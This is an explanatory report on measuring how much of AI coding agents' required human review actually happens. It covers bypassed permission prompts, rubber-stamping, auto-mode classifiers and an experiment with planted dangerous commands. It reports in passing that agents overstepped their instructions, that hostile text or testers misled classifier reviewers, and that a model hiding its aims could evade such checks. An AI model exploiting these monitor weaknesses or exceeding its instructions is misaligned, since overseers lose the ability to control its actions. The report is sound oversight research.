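# Measuring the gap between required and actual human review of AI agent actions

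## Required, recorded and actual human review

An AI agent is an AI system that can act through software as well as produce text. If a user's disk is full, a chatbot can explain how to free some space, while an agent can find the large files and delete them. Organisations use agents to write and run program code, answer customers, update records and move money. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so many organisations have a policy listing the actions that a person must review. But users can switch the review off, and reviewers can click "approve" without reading, which leaves the same log entry as a careful check. To find the shortfall, an organisation has to compare the reviews its policy requires, the reviews its logs record and the reviews people actually carried out.

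### Agents, actions and forms of review

There is no agreed definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system equipped with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other programs or sending messages to other agents. This definition is useful for counting because each use of a tool can be treated as one action. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, uses a stricter definition that requires the system to have write access to a computer and be able to choose its tools.

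The number of actions depends on what counts as one action. An agent may delete 200 files with one command or with 200, and an approval screen may combine several changes into a single request. An organisation can choose any unit, but it has to use the same one in the policy, the log and the count of reviews.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, distinguishes an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions allow it to do) from its autonomy (how far it decides for itself how to proceed). *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, likewise distinguishes what an agent can do, which depends on its tools, from how much it does alone, which depends on its configuration. Two teams can therefore run the same agent with the same tools, with one approving every command and the other approving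 none. The review rate has to be measured where the agent runs because it isn't in the product's specification.

Approval before the action is the easiest form of review to count. The agent pauses and asks a person to approve the action, for example through a permission prompt before it runs a command or changes a file. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), major agent platforms have converged on this pattern, and the agent resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers a simple confirmation and a version that also lets the person change the action's details before it runs. Some platforms also let a person review the agent's plan before it starts work.

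In monitoring, a person watches the agent as it runs and can stop or redirect it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of human oversight on monitoring and intervening. Anthropic argues for this form of oversight on the grounds that good oversight depends on being in a position to intervene when it matters. It found that experienced users of its coding agent approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. Monitoring is hard to measure because attentive watching leaves no trace unless the person interrupts, so a session without interruptions may have been watched carefully or not at all.

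Checking afterwards ranges from auditing last month's payments to a colleague reading changed code before it goes into use. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which often uses data from days or weeks and leads people to redesign or retrain the system. A later check can find a pattern that no single approval would reveal, but it cannot bring back a deleted database.

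Most deployments fall within the four levels that IMDA describes: a person approves every action, only significant steps, only critical steps and failures, or nothing, though audits may follow. The trade publication TechInformed reports an example from the middle of that range, guidance from government agencies that calls for human approval of high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records.

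### Three rates and the log behind them

An in-scope action is an agent action that the policy says a person must review. Three rates describe what becomes of such actions:

- required review rate = in-scope actions ÷ all agent actions
- recorded review rate = in-scope actions for which a log shows a human decision ÷ in-scope actions
- effective review rate = in-scope actions that a person examined before deciding ÷ in-scope actions

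The review gap is the share of in-scope actions that no person examined, or one minus the effective review rate. The definitions fit most directly when a person approves an action before it happens. The same calculation works for monitoring and later checks if "decision" means the reviewer's recorded conclusion that the action may stand.

*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, lists what to record for each approval: the reviewer's identity, the times of the notification and the response, the operation, the decision and any escalation to someone else. It also advises storing the material behind the request before notifying the reviewer, including the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences. These records are enough to reconstruct an approval but not quite enough to compute the rates, because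 a log of requests omits actions that never produced one. The log has to start from the agent's actions and attach approvals to them.

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Action, its target, and whether it ran | Counting all actions in one unit |
| Risk class, and the rule that assigned it | Deciding whether the action is in scope, and checking that decision later |
| Route: prompt, standing permission, or prompts off | Finding in-scope actions that reached nobody |
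| Reviewer | Telling a person's approval from an automatic one |
| What the reviewer saw | Judging whether examination was possible at all |
| Time of request and time of response | Computing the time per approval |
| Decision, including refusals, timeouts and escalations | Computing the recorded review rate |

An analyst can compute the required and recorded rates from these fields by counting. The effective rate needs further evidence, because no field shows whether anyone read the request. Financial auditors face the same problem. In *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (2013), staff of the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, told auditors that confirming a manager's sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the manager's review works. Auditors should instead select some reviews, repeat the analysis with the information the reviewer had, and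 check whether the reviewer investigated the differences that needed it. They also may not infer that a control works merely because no errors turned up in the accounts. By the same reasoning, a month without an incident is weak evidence that anyone read the requests.

### What counts as examining

The effective rate depends heavily on the threshold for "examined". *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides data on the size of this effect. In the study, 36 people completed short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that it broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functionality. In one task, the code ignored refunds when it added up a member's charges. Re-running the supplied example would not necessarily expose the fault, but entering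 a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

The researchers traced 71 attempts at tasks with silent defects. In 65 of them (92%), the participant did something beyond running the compulsory check, even if it was only asking the agent to review its own code. In 40 (56%), the participant tested or questioned something related to the task's requirements. In 35 (49%), this produced evidence that could reveal the defect, though in five of those the participant had the evidence on screen and misread it. Participants resolved 28 defects (39%). An organisation would report a 92% examination rate for these reviewers if it counted any activity as examination, but 56% if it required attention to the relevant risk.

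The stricter threshold is more useful because the policy requires review to address a particular risk. The 39% is the catch rate, the share of faulty actions that reviewers stop. Dissanayake and colleagues call this kind of success "effective oversight", whereas the effective review rate counts examination whether or not it succeeds. A person can read a command carefully and still miss what is wrong with it. The distinction matters because a reviewer who looked and missed the problem needs better information or more skill, while one who never looked needs a different remedy.

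Reviewers' stated confidence does not establish whether they actually reviewed an action. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 attempts where they missed the defect. Time was more informative: they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. Eye movements and heart measurements gave no reliable signal. Time per approval is better for ruling out examination than for proving it. Nobody reads a long script in one second, but a request that stays open for ten minutes may only mean that the reviewer was away. These were short tasks with planted defects, and the share resolved ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the spread between the thresholds is more useful than the percentages themselves, which do not carry over to other workplaces.

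### A worked example

In this invented example, a company's agents carry out 200,000 actions in a month. Its policy requires a person to review all 10,000 risky ones, so the required review rate is 5%. Of these risky actions, 3,000 run in places where users have switched off permission prompts. The other 7,000 produce prompts, and people answer every one. They examine 2,800 (40%) and approve the remaining 4,200 without looking.

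The company's dashboard divides prompts answered by prompts shown and displays 100%. The recorded review rate is 7,000 out of 10,000, or 70%. The effective review rate is 2,800 out of 10,000, or 28%. The review gap is therefore 72 percentage points, and it splits into two parts:

- bypass: 100% − 70% = 30 points, from in-scope actions that never reached a reviewer
- rubber-stamping: 70% − 28% = 42 points, from approvals that people gave without examining the action

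The subtraction works only if the log counts human decisions alone. If the software writes "approved" beside each action that ran with prompts off, the recorded rate rises to 100% and the whole gap looks like rubber-stamping. The example also assumes that all 4,200 unexamined decisions were approvals, although a reviewer can refuse an action without reading it.

Separating bypass from rubber-stamping shows how much each repair can achieve. Turning prompts on everywhere would eliminate the 30 points of bypass, but if reviewers still examine 40% of the requests they receive, the effective rate would rise only 12 points, from 28% to 40%. If they have time to examine only 2,800 requests a month, the rate would stay at 28%, and the 30 points of bypass would become rubber-stamping. In either case, the dashboard would show 100%, as it did before the change.

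Both parts of the gap occur in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had set the agent to run everything without asking, because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a request to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. These 31 are only loosely cases of rubber-stamping, because the user may have read the whole prompt and still had no chance to examine the action. The log therefore needs a field for what the reviewer saw. The counts come from reported cases, so they don't show how often these problems occur in ordinary use.

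Bypass can also begin with a real approval. AWS describes standing permissions, where a reviewer approves a pattern of operation once and later matching operations run without a new request. The log then shows a reviewer only for the first operation. AWS accepts standing permissions for routine work if each grant covers a specific command or resource and somebody can revoke it. It advises against grants that cover all future operations of a given type, which remove human oversight from the entire class.

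### Risky actions that leave the denominator

Both parts of the gap are shares of the actions the company counts as in scope, so they leave out any action it wrongly counts as out of scope. Suppose the invented company's software labels another 2,500 risky actions as routine. They run without a prompt, and nobody notices the missing reviews because the log shows that none were required. Under the policy's wording, 12,500 actions were in scope, including these 2,500.

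| Share of in-scope actions | As the log classes them (10,000) | As the policy defines them (12,500) |
|---|---|---|
| Examined | 28% | 22.4% |
| Approved without examination | 42% | 33.6% |
| Prompts switched off | 30% | 24% |
| Wrongly classed as routine | not counted | 20% |
| Review gap | 72% | 77.6% |

Such errors can be accidental, as when a rule looks for the word "delete" and the agent empties a table with a different command. Attackers can also cause them. AWS warns that if a language model sorts the requests and reads the same untrusted content as the agent, hostile text could lead the model to mark a request as low-risk. AWS recommends using fixed rules for the final classification, with a model's assessment as an optional input that the rules check.

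The log doesn't show this leak, but the company can find it by drawing a random sample of actions labelled routine and having a person classify them again from the policy's text. Here 2,500 of the 190,000 actions labelled routine carry the wrong label, about 1.3%, so a sample of 1,000 would turn up around 13. From those 13, the company could estimate the true number only roughly, at between 1,300 and 4,200, but that is much better than assuming zero.

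The company could raise its effective review rate from 28% to 40% without reviewing any more actions if it reclassified as routine the 3,000 actions that run with prompts off. The required review rate would then fall from 5% to 3.5%, so readers who saw both rates would know to ask why. They would miss the reclassification if the company published only the effective rate.

### A gap against policy and a gap against need

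The review gap takes the policy as given. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) instead defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight is needed and how much people achieve. The paper covers the use of AI to do AI research and proposes metrics for both quantities. It also separates oversight achieved from oversight capacity, which is the expertise, staff and tools that make oversight possible. An organisation may leave capacity unused because of cost or negligence, so the number of qualified reviewers does not show the effective review rate.

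An organisation can close its review gap and still have a large oversight gap. If the invented company rewrites its policy so that only deletions of customer records need a person's review, and its reviewers examine all 500 of those actions each month, its effective review rate is 100%. The other 9,500 actions are as risky as before, and the company fully complies with a policy that requires too little review. The PCAOB asks auditors to test for both kinds of failure. Design effectiveness is whether a control would prevent or detect serious errors if competent people operated it as prescribed. Operating effectiveness, which the review gap measures, is whether competent people do operate it that way.

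A policy that requires review of more actions is not necessarily better. AWS lists sending every agent action to a person among the mistakes to avoid, because it tires reviewers and produces rubber-stamp approvals. A company with a 72-point gap may be leaving dangerous actions unreviewed, or it may have required review of thousands of actions that never needed it. The effective review rate cannot distinguish these cases. Somebody has to judge how much review the actions need, which is harder than making any of the counts above.

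### Why people stop examining

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its strength varies with the task, the interface and people's accountability. Experts are subject to it too. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, cited in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), found that training and instructions had not prevented it. An organisation with a large review gap therefore has little reason to expect that reminding reviewers to read carefully will narrow it much.

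People also become less vigilant as an agent succeeds. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to the prompts they answer, with Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task the agent had visibly failed. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, and the researchers treat the result as suggestive.

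Mitchell and colleagues propose checking logs for reviewers who spend less time on each approval while still approving the same share of requests, which may indicate fading attention. This pattern alone is ambiguous because reviewers also get faster as they learn the work. Mitchell and colleagues therefore also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, which gives more direct evidence. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people adapt to whatever the organisation measures. A reviewer who knows that quick approvals draw scrutiny can wait before clicking.

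Even an unbiased reviewer with perfect concentration has limited hours. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents act faster and at greater scale than their overseers can follow, and notes that it can persist unnoticed well before anything fails. An organisation can estimate it in advance. If reviewing one risky action properly takes three minutes, the invented company's 10,000 actions a month need 500 hours of review, the full working time of more than three people. The 2,800 actions it examined took 140 hours, about one person's monthly working time. Employing only one reviewer therefore capped the company's effective review rate at roughly 28%, whatever its policy required.

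## Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. By default, it originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. That default works as a review policy that covers commands and file changes but not reading or searching files. Users could loosen it, and many did. Anthropic's telemetry (product usage data) covers both the answers people gave to permission prompts and the settings they used to avoid them.

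### How people answered

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But the same users rejected 39% of plans, in which Claude describes the changes it intends to make.

Neither post gives the number of prompts or the period its approval rate covers, so the rise from 93% to 97% is hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have proposed fewer actions worth refusing. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that a 97% rate suggests many people approve by reflex. That conclusion depends on which actions triggered a prompt and how many of them should have been refused.

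### Actions that never reached a prompt

Anthropic published three measures of how users avoid prompts, each with a different denominator.

| What Anthropic counted | Share | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote an allow-rule for shell commands | 49.5% | Active command-line users, as of June 2026 |
| Used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command | 62% | Users |
| Started in bypass mode | 25% | Interactive sessions |

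An allow-rule is a line in a settings file that lets matching commands run without a prompt. A narrow rule might cover only the command that runs a project's tests. A rule covering every command that begins with "python" permits almost anything, because Python will run whatever program the agent writes. Anthropic reports 5% for rules that allow any shell command and another 43% for rules like the Python one. If those are shares of all active command-line users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares of the users who wrote rules, about 24% of active users have a very broad rule. The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

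Clicking "don't ask again" in a prompt creates a similar rule. Like the standing permissions that AWS describes, the rule leaves only the first decision in the approval statistics. Bypass mode switches off nearly all prompts, so a session that starts in it adds almost no approvals or refusals.

None of the three measures gives the share of actions needed to calculate the review gap. The 62% includes people who clicked "don't ask again" once, on a harmless command. The 25% could understate the problem, because people may use bypass mode for their longest jobs. If sessions in bypass mode contained three times as many actions as other sessions, they would account for half of all actions.

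These habits also change the approval rate among the prompts that remain. Suppose a user sees 100 prompts and refuses three, for an approval rate of 97%. Sixty of the prompts were for test runs, which the user always approves. If the user writes a rule to allow test runs automatically, 40 prompts remain, and the same three refusals give an approval rate of 92.5%, although the user is no more attentive than before. Bypass mode can lower the overall rate if careless users switch to it, or raise the rate if the users who switch are experienced ones who knew what to refuse.

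Organisations that export their own Claude Code logs can look for the missing actions. According to Anthropic's telemetry documentation, each permission decision is labelled with its source. The label is "user" if a person answered, and "config" if the action was allowed or blocked automatically because of a rule, a mode or the tool being harmless. The "config" label doesn't distinguish between these causes. The log also names the tool, which separates file reads from shell commands, but doesn't separate a harmless shell command that never needed a prompt from a risky one that ran under a blanket allow-rule. That requires the text of the command, which the log includes only if the organisation turns on detailed logging.

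In an ordinary interactive session, commands that match a saved "don't ask again" rule get the "config" label. In non-interactive sessions and those run through Anthropic's developer kit, later commands that match the rule keep the "user" label from the original choice. Anyone who counts "user" labels in those sessions will therefore attribute automatic approvals to a person and mistake bypass for rubber-stamping.

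OpenAI found similar habits among people using its coding agent, Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and by default asks the user before doing anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes users who switched to a mode with no such limits, and a "sizable minority" inside OpenAI who allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file permanently approved a command that launches Codex with its checks switched off.

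### What an approval rate can establish

If 2% of requests deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of them. That is a higher approval rate than the one Anthropic cites as a sign of reflexive clicking. The same rate can also come from reviewers of very different quality, as in this invented example with 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
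| Harmless requests refused | 10 of 980 | 30 of 980 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 0% |

Reviewer B's refusals may not be random. People also refuse because they have changed their minds or want the agent to try a different method, and the log records those refusals the same way it records one that prevented serious harm.

The general relation is:

refusal rate = (b × c) + ((1 − b) × f)

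Here b is the share of requests that deserve refusal, c is the catch rate, and f is the share of harmless requests that people refuse anyway. Because f cannot be negative, the catch rate is at most the refusal rate divided by b. With a refusal rate of 3%, the formula puts no limit on the catch rate if 2% of requests are harmful. If 6% are harmful, reviewers caught at most half of them, and if 10% are harmful, at most 30%. An approval rate can be used to prove that reviewers are missing harmful requests, but only with an estimate of b. An organisation could get this estimate by having an expert judge a random sample of past requests. Anthropic's posts don't include one.

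A high approval rate does not by itself show that requests went unexamined. OpenAI's Auto-review feature, for example, passes Codex's requests to a second AI agent, which assesses each one. Trębacz and colleagues report that this reviewer approved 99.1% of requests in OpenAI's internal traffic. In a separate test on synthetic cases where the agent making the request had overstepped its instructions, the reviewer refused 90.3%. The 99.1% figure is not a benchmark for Claude Code, because the requests came from a different product and different users.

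Time per approval would be more informative than the approval rate because it can show which approvals came too fast for anyone to have read the request. Anthropic says Claude Code has a tracing feature, off by default, that can record how long each action waited for a permission decision. Neither of Anthropic's posts reports these times.

### Why people refuse more plans than commands

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, so the 97% can't be explained by users approving whatever appears on the screen. They evidently read many of the plans. But rejecting a plan means something different from refusing a command, so the 39% doesn't show that they would refuse more commands if they read them.

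According to Anthropic's documentation, a user who doesn't accept a plan selects "No, keep planning" and tells Claude what to change. Much of the 39% may therefore be requests for revision, which a user might make because a safe plan has the wrong design.

People also have more opinions about plans than about commands. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, used a model to identify the decisions in each session and who made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. A user who lets the agent choose the commands has little reason to object to most of them. And if the user has already corrected the plan, the commands should surprise them less.

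In the formula, b and f are probably both higher for plans, so even a reviewer who examined everything would refuse more plans than commands. The contrast would therefore be expected whether or not people were rubber-stamping commands. It does suggest that human attention is easier to obtain for plans. An organisation that wants people to think about an agent's work may get more from asking them to review one plan than 50 commands, provided that somebody or something still checks whether the commands stay within the plan.

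### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's own February 2026 study of agent autonomy supports a more favourable reading of the bypass figures. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, and a session usually contains several.

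On this reading, users supervise differently as they gain experience. New users check each step in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Judging by approval logs alone, their oversight would seem to drop sharply even if they were watching closely.

The study supports this only in part. Both trends compare users by experience, not by approval setting, so the additional interruptions may not have come from sessions that ran without prompts. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Most interruptions seem to have little to do with danger. When Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 of them, the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of those corrections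 may have prevented harm, but stopping a dangerous action wasn't among the five most common reasons.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Like a 97% approval rate, this doesn't prove neglect on its own, but it does show how little visible evidence of supervision there is. In the study of 400,000 sessions, each instruction led to about 10 actions on average, so an interruption in 9% of turns would be roughly one for every 110 actions.

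Long turns are harder to monitor. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which a person can easily follow, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, quotes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. The agent had worked until 5 a.m. without any useful monitoring, and any human review came afterwards, when someone read the code.

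### A classifier in the reviewer's place

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier (a second AI model) makes most of the decisions about whether an action may run. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as an option that users had to turn on. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's current documentation lists it as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Users who had chosen another default keep their choice, and organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still start in manual mode.

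The classifier doesn't see everything. As Anthropic described the original design, an action passes through up to three stages:

1. Tools that only read or search run immediately, as do commands covered by the user's narrow allow-rules. Auto mode suspends the broad rules, such as those for all Python commands, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the check.
2. File edits inside the project folder also run without a check, on the grounds that people can inspect them later through version control, the system that records changes to the code.
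3. The classifier judges the rest, including most shell commands and anything sent to outside services. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reconsiders those.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow an action it should block. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

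In the March tests, the full system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, which the company counts as false alarms. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The test included some of the 52 because an employee had refused them at the time, so the set favours human reviewers and cannot show whether people would miss more or fewer. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. For instance, it might treat "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

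Anthropic later strengthened the classifier with the help of Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but cautions that this is weak evidence of the miss rate in ordinary use. It also cites an experiment with 1,053 paid testers and a comparison of flagged sessions. Auto mode did better than human approval in both.

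OpenAI's Auto-review does the same job for actions that would cross the boundary of Codex's sandbox. OpenAI's documentation calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the same actions still need approval, but from a different reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands. They also say it offers no protection against a model that hides its aims, since such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not check.

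### How a default changes the required rate

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect on human review with an example based on OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 need approval. Under the older default, all 720 would have gone to the user. With Auto-review, the second agent approves 713 and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer route in four of those seven cases and stops to ask the user in the other three.

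How this affects the review gap depends on who sets the policy. The table assumes that people examined 40% of requests under manual approval and now examine all three requests that still reach them.

| | Manual approval | Auto-review, policy follows the product | Auto-review, policy still requires a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-scope actions | 720 | 3 | 720 |
| Required review rate | 7.2% | 0.03% | 7.2% |
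| Actions a person examined | 288 | 3 | 3 |
| Effective review rate | 40% | 100% | 0.4% |
| Review gap | 60% | 0% | 99.6% |

The middle column describes an organisation that never wrote its own policy and relied on the product to ask for approval when it should. Its review gap disappears, although people examine 285 fewer actions. The right-hand column describes an organisation whose policy still requires a person to approve these actions. A software update may have put it in that position without any decision by its managers. Neither figure shows whether the agent has become more or less dangerous. If the classifier stops more harmful actions than distracted people did, the second organisation may be safer with a review gap of 99.6% than it was with one of 60%, though it would still be breaking its own policy.

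Anthropic's documentation lists no separate source label in the log for decisions by the auto mode classifier, and automatic decisions that result from the active mode are labelled "config". An organisation that wants to report human and machine review separately therefore has to record the mode each action ran in.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the change because it sells Claude Code, and an agent that waits for approval gets less done. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Anthropic says that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, although those who chose to adopt it may already have been more productive. In its February study, Anthropic had argued that rules requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer,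 a position that also suits its product. The telemetry may still be accurate, but Anthropic chose which figures to publish, and outsiders can't check the 97% or calculate the times per approval.

Anthropic advises users to review Claude's actions themselves instead of using auto mode for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. In March it wrote that for someone who carefully approves every action, the classifier is arguably a step backwards. Some customers already set similar limits. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto, a business software company, who turns off auto mode when working on production infrastructure and verifies each action manually. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

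An organisation's administrators can make such exceptions binding by turning auto mode off or writing "ask" rules, which force a permission prompt for particular commands even in auto mode. Anthropic says these rules match the command as written. If the agent reaches the same result with a different command, the request may therefore go to the classifier instead of a person.

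## A test with 1,053 people and one dangerous command

Anthropic's telemetry shows how often people approve permission prompts, but not how many of those prompts they should have refused. An experiment can measure mistaken approvals by using a request whose right answer the experimenters already know. Anthropic published the results of one such experiment in August 2026, in the post announcing that auto mode would become Claude Code's default.

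The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command could not run, because only the text on the screen had changed.

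The testers refused the command 143 times out of 1,053 (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped the command, and the rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
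| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The 95% confidence interval for the human catch rate runs from about 11.5% to 15.7%, so chance cannot explain the difference. The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second check behind the classifier. They stopped six of the 116 commands it allowed, which would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16. People and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because some looked less dangerous than others.

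A catch rate alone doesn't show which of two reviewers is better, because a reviewer that refused everything would score 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers or the classifier refused in this experiment. The classifier probably didn't reach 89% by blocking indiscriminately, because its false-alarm rate was low in the March tests, but those tests used different actions and an earlier version of the classifier.

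A plainly dangerous command that nobody asked for is also fairly easy for the classifier to catch. Its known weakness is misjudging what the user has agreed to. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, particularly because some file edits go unchecked.

### Catching a command and reading it

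The 13.6% is a catch rate, and the effective review rate depends on how many people examined the command. If nobody refuses a command without reading it, the two are related as follows:

catch rate = share of commands examined × share of examined commands refused

If testers who read the command refused it 90% of the time, about 15% of them read it. If they refused it only half the time, about 27% read it. The more obvious the danger, the closer the catch rate comes to the share of prompts that people read. An organisation that wants to measure reading should plant commands that any competent reader would refuse, and use subtle ones to measure skill.

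Anthropic describes its commands as clearly dangerous, which suggests that most testers who approved one hadn't read it. Some may have read the command and approved it anyway, because deleting files in a disposable test environment harms nobody.

A planted prompt also tests only whether people review the requests that reach them, so even a perfect test of reading would produce a figure of 40% for the invented company, not its effective review rate of 28%.

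### Early and late prompts

About 17% of testers blocked the dangerous command when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% did after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed flat. The drop among testers is most naturally explained by fatigue or habit, but it could also reflect differences between the groups, because each tester faced only one dangerous command. Testers who approve without reading also get through prompts faster. If the experimenters planted the command after a set time rather than a set number of prompts, the group that had already seen 50 or more would include more of these testers. Anthropic doesn't describe how it chose when to plant the command or how many testers were in each group.

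Because of the decline, the 13.6% also depends on when the tests took place. If fatigue caused the drop, someone who answers hundreds of prompts in a day may be closer to the 5%.

### Testers and working developers

The testers differed from ordinary users in ways that could push the result in either direction. They didn't know the code, so they were less able to judge what a command would damage, and they wouldn't have to repair the damage. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful, or made them hurry through the prompts to finish the coding task they thought they were being judged on. Because each person was tested only once, the result also can't show whether a few people read every prompt or everyone reads them occasionally.

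Evidence from real work suggests that the lack of a personal stake is not the whole explanation. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. For six of the seven types, the 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than the others.

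Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

Many of these developers do stop agents, though. About a third said a risky or destructive command was among their reasons for intervening. The survey relies on self-reports, and "often" can't be converted into a share of approvals. The survey makes a large review gap in real work plausible, but it doesn't show that the catch rate there is close to 13.6%.

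### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One scale measured the severity of the harm: overwriting a scratch file was a 0, deleting rows from a live database a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code a 10. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

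These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk in an ordinary session. If, for example, the safety systems flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would occur in 6.3 manual sessions per 100,000 and 7.2 auto mode sessions per 100,000. Auto mode would then have the higher rate of harm, despite its lower percentage among flagged sessions. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates. If actions blocked by the classifier can also cause a session to be flagged, the auto mode group would include extra sessions in which no harm occurred.

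Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves, and those who do so put their most dangerous work in the manual group, where a mistake is more likely to reach severity 7 however well they review. The accounts that opted in may also differ from the rest, for example if companies with confidential code tend to opt out.

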